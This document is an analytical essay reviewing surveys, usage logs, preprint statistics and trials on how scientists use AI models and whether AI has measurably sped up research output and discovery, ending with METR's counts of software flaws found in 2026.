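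More than two-thirds of the scientists had also used ChatGPT to come up with ideas or refine them, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. Scientists who were looking for a direction often asked the model what to investigate. Those already working on a specific question usually gave it to the model to improve or assess. The research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik worries that asking AI for ideas could draw scientists towards topics that are already popular. This is most likely when they ask the model what to investigate.

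On average, scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The answers may get worse as the science gets harder, or scientists may have more to say about difficult work in their own specialty. The figure excludes checking done outside the chat, such as running the code or looking up a reference, so it probably understates how much time verification takes.

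Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Hermle, Jones, Althoff and colleagues, has the most detailed breakdown of tasks. The best account of its method is *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a long summary on a Korean programming forum. The team analysed 207,049 research sessions from personal accounts between 2 August and 30 September 2026, before Anthropic released its November models. Of these, 128,914 were in Claude's chat and office-work apps and 78,135 were in Claude Code, where the team counted only sessions in which a person gave the instructions. The team also surveyed 528 scientists.

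A language model read each session and assigned it a field and a task from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks in 318 subfields that Althoff helped build. The team kept only these labels, not the scientists' data or hypotheses. Fields with more researchers generally had more sessions, but computer scientists, who make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions. Chemistry and medicine had fewer sessions than their numbers of researchers would suggest.

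### Use and capability, task by task

The Anthropic team compared each task's share of Claude sessions with its share of research time to decide whether scientists use Claude a lot for that task. If scientists used Claude equally for everything, a task that takes 10% of their research time would account for 10% of the sessions. The last two columns give the share of sessions divided by the share of research time. The time shares leave out teaching, reviewing and other duties, which SciNet estimates take up 63.4% of a researcher's working time.

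| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions | Ratio, Claude | Ratio, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Drafting a manuscript was the most common single task, making up 18.6% of Claude sessions and 11.1% of Claude Code sessions. But when the team asked scientists which activities matter most for research results, the scientists ranked ideas first and data gathering second. Of the kinds of work in the table, these are the two for which they use Claude least.

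The team also had a language model rate how well AI could do each task in theory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that tasks in the top fifth of the ratings made up about twice as large a share of Claude use as of research time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code use. Scientists hardly used either product for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks. Use follows estimated capability fairly closely, as we would expect if scientists try models on many things and keep the uses that work.

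This is some evidence for a capability limit, but the shares always add up to 100%, so they don't show how much of their work scientists do with Claude. The table could look the same whether scientists used Claude to analyse one data set in twenty or nineteen in twenty. If it were one in twenty, most of the benefit of existing models in data analysis would still be unused. The ratings also come from a language model rather than from tests, and the model may rate a task highly partly because its training data describes people using AI for that task.

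Physical work is the clearest example of something the models can't do and scientists don't ask them to do. Collecting clinical samples or running biochemical measurements takes up a lot of a laboratory's time and leaves Claude little to do. This is mostly an experimental limit, since improving the chatbot or training its users wouldn't get the samples collected. But some data gathering happens online, where scientists may use Claude heavily, so the low ratio in the table is an average of very different tasks.

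The low figure for ideas is harder to explain. Anthropic suggests that scientists may come up with ideas during sessions that the classifier labels as analysis, that some prefer to think up their own, and that some consider current AI poor at generating ideas. The classifier gives each session only one task, so it might miss many of the ideas that come up during other work. This would fit OpenAI's finding that most scientists had used ChatGPT for ideas at some point. Only the third reason is a capability limit, and the ratings Bao and colleagues collected from scientists give it some support.

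The software around a model may matter too. In a separate sample from the research app Claude Science, 8% of sessions were about ideas and hypotheses, slightly more than the 7.1% of research time that scientists spend on them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports that in biology and biomedicine, Claude worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73.3% of Claude Science sessions, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude. Better models can't explain much of the difference, since the app runs on existing ones. But people who choose a research app probably bring it longer tasks, and the comparison doesn't separate the app's effect from that of its users.

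The best evidence that models go unused comes from comparing people who do similar work. In early 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents* reports that 39% of the economists and 4% of the education researchers used coding agents. Both groups analyse data with statistical software, and an agent that can write the code for one can usually write it for the other. Within the same discipline and career stage, researchers with typically male names used coding agents more than twice as often as those with typically female names. Researchers at the top 25 universities used them 40% more than others. A model's ability doesn't depend on the user's name or employer, so differences like these must come from adoption.

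They don't show how much science loses as a result. An education researcher with a small survey to analyse may need an agent less than an economist with millions of tax records does. The groups that use agents less may be right to wait if checking an agent's code takes them longer than writing their own.

Use of agents seems to be much lower outside the companies' own samples. In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang (2026) estimated that about 2.1% of scientists whose GitHub profiles are linked to ORCID, a register of researchers, were using Claude Code in February 2026. Yang expected about 10% by the end of the year if growth continued. The estimate for economists and social scientists was at most 3.4%, roughly a tenth of what economists reported in Anthropic's survey. Yang counted one product, presumably only where it left a trace on GitHub, while the survey asked about every coding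 agent. Even so, the gap is too large to treat either figure as the true rate.

In the drug industry, the pattern of use resembles the one in Anthropic's logs. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 Pistoia Alliance survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 21% in research analysis, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet laboratory, where people handle chemicals and cells. Another survey in the same article found that 45% of 150 bench scientists were using public AI tools through personal accounts, which employers would miss if they counted only the licences they buy.

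### The hours they report

Scientists in the Google survey said that AI saved them just under 7 hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists, who estimated that ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast. They thought that without AI, research programming would take almost three times as long and coming up with ideas would take twice as long.

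Scientists who save only seven hours a week can still be right that AI halves the time their tasks take, because it may help with only some of their work. Suppose a scientist works 45 hours a week and would need 52 hours to do the same work without AI. If AI halves the time for every task it helps with, those tasks now take 7 hours instead of 14, so they would make up 27% of the work without AI. The overall speed-up is 52/45, or 1.16, which means the scientist gets through about 16% more work in a week.

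About 45% of OpenAI's respondents said that having to check or correct answers made the model less useful to them. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists spend substantial time on verification, and their respondents reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift towards safer questions. The backlog supports the view that laboratory work limits the pace of research, because a field short of ideas wouldn't have one. But if AI has mainly added weak hypotheses, a better model might shorten the backlog by ranking them, and model capability would be part of the limit.

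Time saved and value gained are also different measures, and METR asked about them separately when it surveyed 349 technical workers in May 2026. Suppose a postdoc takes on one of METR's "Cadillac tasks", a literature review that takes one day with AI and would take ten without it. If the postdoc would otherwise have spent that day on an experiment two-thirds as valuable, AI has raised the value of the day by half. A survey of speed alone would record a tenfold speed-up, and multiplying that figure by the number of scientists would greatly overestimate the effect on science.

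The Google figure of 7 hours may include time saved on tasks that scientists would never have done by hand. They may be comparing their week with one in which they did all the same tasks without AI. The saving is smaller if they compare it with the week they would actually have had. Respondents could reasonably make either comparison.

In OpenAI's survey, 98% of scientists expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field, mostly because research tasks would take less time. About half thought that some discoveries would come three to six years sooner, according to *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The social scientists in Anthropic's earlier survey were more cautious about their field. Although 88% rated AI's effect on their own productivity above 5 on a 10-point scale, 70% were more optimistic about their own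 work than about their discipline. Anthropic's researchers suspect that respondents feared more papers than reviewers could handle. The results may differ partly because the surveys asked different questions, since a field can make discoveries faster and still have too many papers.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic also used an economic model to estimate how much AI could increase research output on the same budget. If scientists widely adopt AI for whatever it can already do, output rises 1.41-fold in chemistry, 1.96-fold in computing and 2.02-fold in statistics. In the most ambitious scenario, where AI does every non-physical stage of a project by itself, output rises 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and statistics, but only three- to four-fold in biology, chemistry and materials science. The team describes these as scenarios, not forecasts, and they don't fully account for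 the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses.

The speed-up formula gives a rough check on the reported speed-ups. Since the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *s*), *s* must be at least 1 − 1/speed-up. That is 29% of research time for chemistry, 49% for computing and 50% for statistics. These shares are believable. Data analysis and writing alone take up 43.6% of research time on average, though AI doesn't do all of either instantly. Chemists also spend more time at the bench than statisticians, which fits their lower share.

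The ambitious scenario doesn't fit the formula so well in laboratory fields. Researchers there spend about 40% of their time on physical work, so AI could take over at most 60%, and the speed-up could not exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. Anthropic's model gives three to four. The gap could come from the experiments that better planning and analysis make unnecessary, which the formula leaves out. Their number depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the two kinds of work. In economists' standard formula, if the non-physical work becomes free and everyone moves to the bench, the limit rises from 2.5 to

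2.5<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>.

If nothing can replace an experiment (σ = 0), the gain is 2.5. With σ = 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, it is 3.4. A gain of three to four requires σ to be between about 0.17 and 0.34. Anthropic's result for laboratories is plausible if thinking can replace experiments to the same small extent that tools can replace programmers' effort. In a field where every result needs its own experiment, 2.5 is the better guess. Either gain depends on people being able to move to the bench and find equipment there.

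The reported hours can't show how much of the models' potential is going unused, because the surveys don't separate time saved on research from time saved on teaching notes, emails and reviews. If the 7 hours saved were spread evenly over a 52-hour week, research would be only 1.16 times as fast, well below the 1.41 to 2.02 times that Anthropic estimates is possible with today's models. But if SciNet's estimate is right, only about 19 of those 52 hours are research. If all 7 hours came out of research, the 19 hours would shrink to 12, a speed-up of about 1.6, and some scientists would already be close to Anthropic's estimate.

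About 40% of the scientists Anthropic surveyed expected models to carry out entire research projects independently by 2030, and about 64% expected it by 2035. Another 16% thought it would never happen.

### Who took part and who did the counting

The people in these samples are probably keener on AI than most scientists. OpenAI's users had applied for access to its models. Anthropic's 528 respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, so their answers poorly represent mathematicians and people who avoid AI. The logs cover only people who use the product, and Anthropic's exclude university and company accounts. These samples are useful for learning what scientists do with AI once they have it, but not how many scientists use it. They probably also overstate the average time saved across science, because people who save little time tend to stop using the tool.

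The automated labels are less reliable than the precise percentages imply. Anthropic's team tested its classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts whose correct labels it knew. The classifier identified the field correctly 83% of the time, the subfield 74% and the task 69%. About half of the transcripts contained wording from the label itself. Without those transcripts, accuracy on tasks fell to 64%.

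These labelling errors probably matter little for the broad pattern. When the team kept only the 60–62% of sessions in which the classifier was most confident, the study's correlations changed by no more than 0.04. If mislabelled sessions are spread roughly at random across other tasks, they make heavily used tasks look less popular and neglected tasks look less neglected, so the real link between capability and use may be stronger than the reported one. The errors matter more when looking for a particular task that models could do but scientists ignore. With three in ten labels wrong, a rare task could appear neglected only because the classifier assigned its sessions to other tasks.

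Al Bayan reports that outside researchers made a similar criticism of OpenAI's study, in which no person read the messages to check the labels. Zhicheng Lin, who studies research practices at Yonsei University in South Korea, thought scientists were still making limited use of AI, especially for data and software. This is close to the adoption view, although Lin was commenting on a sample of people who had asked for the tool.

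Anthropic has reported that such labels can depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups, including METR, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. The groups had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations. Anthropic's own teams revise their questions over several weeks to avoid this, but they can't read the conversations either.

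The companies also have a commercial interest in finding that AI saves time, and each chose what to ask about its own product. Their studies do include unfavorable findings, such as Google's backlog and the small share of Claude sessions about ideas. It would be more reassuring if outsiders could run the same analysis. In the spring pilot, Anthropic could review the outside groups' work only for privacy, confidential information, ways of breaking its usage rules and accuracy, and the groups could publish unwelcome findings.

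### People misjudge their own speed

Scientists may misjudge how much time AI saves them even when they answer honestly and the sample is representative. The best-known demonstration is METR's trial of early 2025, in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

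The developers were experts with daily experience of their own projects. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown no longer applies, because both the models and the tools have improved a great deal. METR's follow-up with newer models estimated that developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, although neither estimate could rule out no effect. These figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers dropped out and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

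The surveys of scientists may overstate the time saved, because people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In the first trial, developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If the scientists in OpenAI's survey made the same error, their reported doubling would be a real speed-up of about 1.34. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same error in other people using later models, and it may be smaller where the saving is obvious, as when a program that used to take a week takes an hour. But people can easily imagine small savings that didn't happen, and an average of 7 hours a week may be the sum of many small savings.

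METR uses Claude Code logs, rather than users' impressions, to estimate time saved. Claude estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compares that estimate with the time the task actually took. In the early results, newer models save users considerably more time than older ones. Claude's estimates correlated with the times METR had measured for tasks in an earlier developer study.

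A correlation isn't enough to establish the size of the speed-up. If Claude guessed exactly twice the true time for every task, its guesses would correlate perfectly with the measured times, but every estimated speed-up would be twice too large. A constant error like this would inflate the figures for older and newer models by the same factor. If people give both the same kind of work, the rise from older to newer models is therefore more trustworthy than the speed-up for any single model, and it is evidence that better models bring larger gains, at least in programming.

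A randomised trial of scientists would be much more informative than another survey. Anthropic is running one with quantitative social scientists, some of whom get access to Claude Code. Its survey of 1,260 researchers was the starting point for the trial. It has not yet published the trial's results.

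## Whether scientists' published output has changed

Until that trial's results are out, papers are the best check on what scientists say about their own speed. Scientists in many fields post preprints on public archives, which record each paper's authors and date. arXiv holds mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv holds biology, and SSRN holds the social sciences, law and humanities. The archives don't record who used AI, so most studies infer it from the papers' wording.

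### Inferring AI use from words

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a detector from abstracts that people wrote before 2023. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite the abstracts, then compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. For example, if people use "underscore" twice in 100,000 words and the model uses it 20 times, finding the word makes it more likely that the model wrote the abstract. The detector combines this evidence across all the words to estimate α, the share of the abstract that a model wrote. Authors count as adopters from the month when one of their abstracts first passes a threshold, such as 10%.

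The detector misses people who heavily edit the model's text and people who use AI only for code or analysis. It can't identify which co-author used the model. The words that suggest AI use also change over time. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that "delve" was nearly absent from papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

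Kusumegi's team estimated the effect of adoption on output with a difference-in-differences comparison, which removes the change that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose adopters go from 2 papers a year to 3, a rise of 50%, while similar authors with no flagged abstract go from 2 to 2.4, a rise of 20%. Adopters then gained 25% relative to the others (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25). This gain is the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

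The team applied this to 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024, excluding the core AI subfields. Compared with similar non-adopters, adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. On bioRxiv, the rise was 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the gain came from easier writing in English, which is what one would expect from the models of 2023 and early 2024.

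### The dispute over adoption dates

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption makes output appear to rise even if AI has no effect. If the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance that it flags at least one of the *n* papers an author posts in a month is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

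The detector flagged about 14.7% of papers. An author who posts one paper in a month therefore has a 15% chance of being counted as an adopter that month, and an author who posts four has a 47% chance, so the method tends to date adoption to busy months.

The month before adoption causes a longer-lasting error because the study uses it as the baseline. By definition, that month contains no flagged paper, and months without one tend to have fewer papers. If an author's papers arrive at random at a steady average of μ a month, the baseline month averages μ(1 − *p*). Output then returns to μ, so it appears to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), or 17% when *p* is 0.147. Renault and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 authors whose output never changed. Tests for the months after adoption found a significant rise in 99.8% of cases.

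They also reproduced the original arXiv analysis, then replaced the detector with rules unrelated to AI use. The real detector gave 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, which means a rise of about 43%. Flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave 0.37, and flagging papers at random gave 0.30. The real detector still gave 0.11 when run on a period before ChatGPT existed.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the size of the error depends on how often a rule flags papers, so the detector should be compared with a random rule that flags papers at the same rate. In that comparison, the detector's estimate was still higher than the random rule's by 0.119, or about 13%. With a stricter threshold for AI use, it was higher by 0.183, or 20%.

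The critics' figures point to nearly the same answer. Their random rule gave 0.16 when it flagged 10% of papers and 0.31 when it flagged 20%, so at 14.7% it would have given about 0.23. Subtracting that from the 0.36 they reproduced leaves 0.13, or roughly a third of the effect. The true remainder may be somewhat larger, since Kusumegi's team showed that even random rules pick out real adopters more often than chance, because adopters post more papers.

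The reply adds four comparisons that avoid the faulty baseline. One uses papers from 2023 to date adoption, then compares the same authors' output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on the threshold, and the same test on earlier data found no effect. This comparison has no control group, and arXiv submissions were in a post-pandemic dip in early 2022, so some of the rise may be recovery. Another adds future adopters to the control group so that the error affects both groups and cancels out. It found a rise of about 7%, which Kusumegi's team regards as a lower bound.

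AI use is still associated with higher output on arXiv, probably by 7% to 25%. The original figures for bioRxiv and SSRN depend on the same dating rule, so they are probably too high as well. Neither team claims to have settled whether AI causes the difference. Scientists may start using a model because they have several papers to write up, in which case their output would have risen anyway.

Total submissions also suggest a modest effect. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found that the number of arXiv papers outside computer science grew 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, about the archive's historical rate. If a third of authors had adopted AI within three years and each posted 36% more papers, growth would have been about 4 percentage points a year higher, which should be visible. If each had posted only 7% more, growth would have been less than one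 point higher.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review, cites work by Filimonovic and colleagues, which found that AI adopters in the social and behavioural sciences were 15% more productive in 2023 and 36% more productive in 2024. That work also infers adoption from text. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) found that, among US federal grants, greater use of language models was associated with more papers from National Institutes of Health grants, though the additional papers were mostly not highly cited. It found no detectable change for National Science Foundation grants.

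### Whole fields up to 2025

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) linked AI use to higher individual output and narrower topics, but its evidence is mostly about older kinds of AI. The team trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. It found 310,957 published between 1980 and March 2025, or 0.75% of the total. The most common methods were statistical techniques and neural networks that predate ChatGPT. The team calls its analysis of the period since ChatGPT preliminary.

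Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage held among scientists with similar early careers, but the team says it can't fully establish that AI caused it. A well-funded laboratory with large data sets is more likely both to use machine learning and to publish a lot.

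To measure breadth, the team turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. It then measured the distance from the centre of a sample of papers to the furthest one. The 4.63% narrowing is how much shorter this distance typically was for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that they were working on one popular problem without building on each other's results. The team attributed the narrowing to AI users gathering where data is plentiful. It is unclear whether language models have the same effect, since they can also help with questions for which there is little data.

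Bekkerman and colleagues looked for such changes in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 across computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences, testing whether trends changed after 2022. Of 14,484 words, 796 became significantly more common, and 199, including "good" and "happen", became less common. The trend in the variety of vocabulary within papers did not change significantly in any field, and scientific terms kept becoming more common.

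Topics stayed about as varied as before in physics and mathematics. In computer science they had been converging since well before 2022, and the convergence slowed slightly after 2021. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but most of the increase in similarity disappeared when 105 standard phrases about licences and authors' roles were removed. Most trends continued as before, with a few exceptions such as faster growth in the number of co-authors on computer science papers from Asia.

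These results don't contradict the narrowing among AI papers. If fewer than 1% of papers use AI and cover slightly less ground, the average for a whole field will hardly change. The study measures how scientists write and organise papers, which may not change even when their results improve.

Brand measured results more directly in about 70,000 arXiv papers. The number of figures, tables and theorems per paper did not jump after 2022, and neither did the share of papers that link to their code. Authors who had posted to arXiv before 2020 appeared on more papers each year. But when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, their output was nearly flat, so the rise came mainly from larger teams.

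### Errors that a model could have caught

Even if AI didn't lead to more theorems, authors could have used it to check their proofs. Brand extracted theorems with their proofs from the theoretical papers and had agents running GPT-5.4 review 4,800 of them. The rate of errors the agents found was, if anything, higher in 2025 than before, though it should have fallen if authors had been checking proofs with AI before posting. Some of the increase came from simple faults, such as mistakes in algebra or proofs that cover less than the theorem claims.

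Brand reads this as a sign of slow diffusion, and the reasoning fits the definition of an adoption limit. Authors want their proofs to be right, and checking one with a model takes little effort. If a model can find a mistake that is still in the paper, the author either didn't use the model or ignored its answer. Better use of the existing model would remove the error, while a more capable model would not help an author who never asks.

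The test also works with an imperfect reviewer. If GPT-5.4 wrongly objects to one in ten proofs each year, the measured error rate is too high throughout, but the trend is still right. The trend would be wrong if false alarms had become more common, for example because newer papers skip more routine steps.

A harder problem is that GPT-5.4 came out after the papers were posted. Authors in early 2025 had only weaker models, which might not have helped them find subtle gaps in a proof. Simple mistakes, which 2025 models could probably have caught, are therefore the best evidence about whether authors had adopted AI. Authors may also have introduced new errors by using AI to write proofs, which would hide any benefit from checking with AI. Brand could learn more by repeating the review on papers from late 2026, whose authors had models like GPT-5.4.

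### A randomised trial of AI feedback

All the comparisons of adopters with non-adopters share the problem that people choose whether to adopt. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which papers received AI feedback. They took 31,020 unrevised arXiv preprints from the first half of 2024. For 15,542 of them, they emailed the authors a link to comments from a language model, along with suggested titles and a grammar check. The other authors received nothing.

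Papers in the feedback group averaged 0.005 more revisions in the following month, or roughly one extra revision for every 200 papers. That is 12.55% above the rate in the other group, which implies about 0.04 revisions per paper without feedback. The effect was clearest for authors outside English-speaking institutions and for those early in their careers or with few citations. For more established authors, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

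The trial measured the effect of offering feedback, and many authors may never have opened the link. If one in ten did, and the others were unaffected, those who opened it would have made 0.05 extra revisions each, more than doubling their rate. The feedback also came one to five months after posting, when many authors had probably moved on. The other group received no email, so an email of any kind might have reminded some authors to revise. The team considers this unlikely, partly because the feedback group also used AI slightly more in later papers, with an average α of 0.150, against 0.142 in the other group.

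A revision is also very different from a discovery, and the team used models from 2024. Still, the trial shows that offering scientists a capable tool without changing how they work can have very little effect.

### The surge of 2026

None of these studies covers the models of 2026. Kusumegi's data end in June 2024 and Hao's in March 2025, the feedback went out in June and August 2024, and the papers that Bekkerman's team and Brand analysed run only to 2025. Counts of arXiv submissions since then are very different.

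Contaldi fitted a trend to each field's monthly arXiv submissions, allowing for the time of year and the number of weekdays in the month, and looked for dates when growth changed. An AI agent did the analysis and wrote the first draft of the paper under Contaldi's direction. For arXiv as a whole, growth changed between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after several companies released models that could work on long tasks by themselves. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above trend. Mathematics submissions were 27% above trend, with 8,203 in September compared with 3,945 a year earlier. The method doesn't depend on detecting AI text, so changes in the models' style can't distort it.

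The rise was greatest in fields that need the least equipment. Particle physics allows a useful comparison because its theorists and experimenters share conferences, funders and publishing habits. Submissions in particle theory grew by 4.3% in January–September 2025 and 21.6% in the same months of 2026, while growth in experimental particle physics fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. Submissions in quantitative biology fell by 3.4%. This is the pattern to expect if experiments limit the pace of laboratory fields, although Contaldi's estimates of how far each group was above its own trend don't show a clear difference between theory and experiment.

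Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, estimated a smaller excess for mathematics than Contaldi did. They compared mathematics with a "synthetic" archive, a weighted average of 18 other arXiv archives that had closely followed it from 2018 to 2025. In January–August 2026 mathematics had 47,127 entries, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025 and 11.9% more than the synthetic archive's 42,113. The estimate is lower partly because the other archives also grew unusually fast in 2026, and the method subtracts shared growth.

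Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the increase in mathematics papers to a larger number of authors. But Nee and colleagues found that the share of authors with at least five submissions in the eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, so some people were also posting more than before. The number of single-author papers in mathematics and condensed-matter physics rose by 70% within a year. Scientists may be using agents for work they would once have shared with a co-author.

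The timing favours a capability limit. Chatbots had no visible effect on submissions outside computer science for three years, and then submissions jumped soon after agents became able to do long tasks. Adoption of a coding agent doesn't explain which fields grew most. In the one survey Contaldi found, economists and social scientists used it most in February 2026 and mathematicians least. But a survey of coding agents would miss mathematicians who use an ordinary chat model. Use of agents was also spreading quickly in early 2026, and Nee and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with both slow adoption and a capability threshold.

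Nobody has yet measured how good the extra papers are. AI helped people solve several well-known mathematical problems in 2026, but those solutions account for very few of the thousands of extra submissions. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written work. Submission counts after that date will partly reflect the limit.

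### More papers and more progress

*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI saves scientists time, they will often do less to improve each paper. In its model, a researcher spends time finding out how valuable a project is, then either drops it or writes it up. Writing it up takes a fixed amount of time for chores such as figures and formatting, plus as much optional time as the researcher chooses, for example on extra checks. Optional work brings diminishing returns, so the researcher should stop when another week on this paper would add less than a week spent on the next project.

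A simple case shows the effect. Suppose every project is equally valuable and *b* months of optional work realise a share 1 − e<sup>−*b*</sup> of its potential. The researcher chooses *b* to maximise the value produced per month:

(1 − e<sup>−*b*</sup>) / (*s* + *a* + *b*).

The table shows the best choice in three situations. In the middle row, AI halves the time it takes to find projects and do chores. In the last row, it doubles the speed of the optional work instead.

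| Situation | *s* + *a* | Best *b* | Months per paper | Share of potential realised | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 months | 1.5 months | 3.5 | 78% | 0.22 |
| AI halves *s* + *a* | 1 month | 1.1 months | 2.1 | 68% | 0.32 |
| AI doubles the speed of optional work | 2 months | 1.0 month | 3.0 | 86% | 0.29 |

Halving the fixed time raises the number of papers by 63% but their total value by only 43%, because the researcher finishes each one less thoroughly. Counting papers would therefore overstate the gain. Faster optional work raises the number of papers by 18% and their total value by 30%, because each paper is better. When Duede and colleagues also allow projects to differ in value, quicker discovery makes researchers choosier about what they publish, and quicker chores make them less choosy.

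The researcher in this model produces more value in every case, so the model doesn't show that AI slows science. For AI to slow science, the extra papers would have to burden other people, such as reviewers who must read unfinished work or colleagues who rely on a result that nobody checked. There is some sign of this burden. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions to that management journal have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's launch, mainly because of AI-generated text of lower quality than human writing. The editors reject most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, but someone still has to look at each one.

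Editors can also no longer treat polished writing as a sign, even an imperfect one, that researchers took care with a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extra papers can slow a whole field's progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet they cite several signs that progress was steady or slowing. In one survey, scientists judged Nobel-winning work from recent decades to be about as important as earlier work, despite enormous growth in funding and staff. Narayanan and Kapoor think the growth in papers may be part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, and when there are too many, they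 fall back on those that are already famous. New ideas are then easily overlooked, which makes unusual work risky for young scientists whom universities judge by how many papers they publish. AI that makes papers easier to produce would strengthen this effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that every measure of progress has flaws. For example, one citation-based index that shows a decline in disruptive papers doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive. It is also hard to tell whether the growth in papers slowed progress or whether problems became harder, so that each advance needed more people and more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that harder problems are the explanation, because new fields keep opening with easy problems of their own.

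AI could also ease the shortage of attention by finding papers that people would otherwise miss, and early evidence suggests it does. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the arXiv papers that people reached through Bing with those they reached through Google after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Bing users began to open more books, newer work and less-cited papers. Researchers who adopted language models also cited slightly newer and less-cited work than before. These findings are the opposite of the crowding that Narayanan and Kapoor fear, but they come from a period when submissions outside computer science were still growing at their old rate.

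## Where discovery has sped up as models improved

Counting discoveries instead of papers avoids the problem of thin papers, but it works only where somebody keeps a record, such as a list of security flaws, unsolved problems or speed records. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) plots every such record the team could find. People in all these fields could use much the same models, so if discovery sped up in some fields and not in others, the differences are evidence about what was holding each one back.

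### METR's counts

The team looked for a bend in each line, with January 2026 as the likely date. This method doesn't rely on people reporting that they used AI, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR checked what it could and expects some mistakes remain.

Discovery sped up most sharply in software security. The table shows how many flaws four projects or companies reported, and its fourth column scales the 2026 figures up to a full year.

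| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (moves data between computers) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

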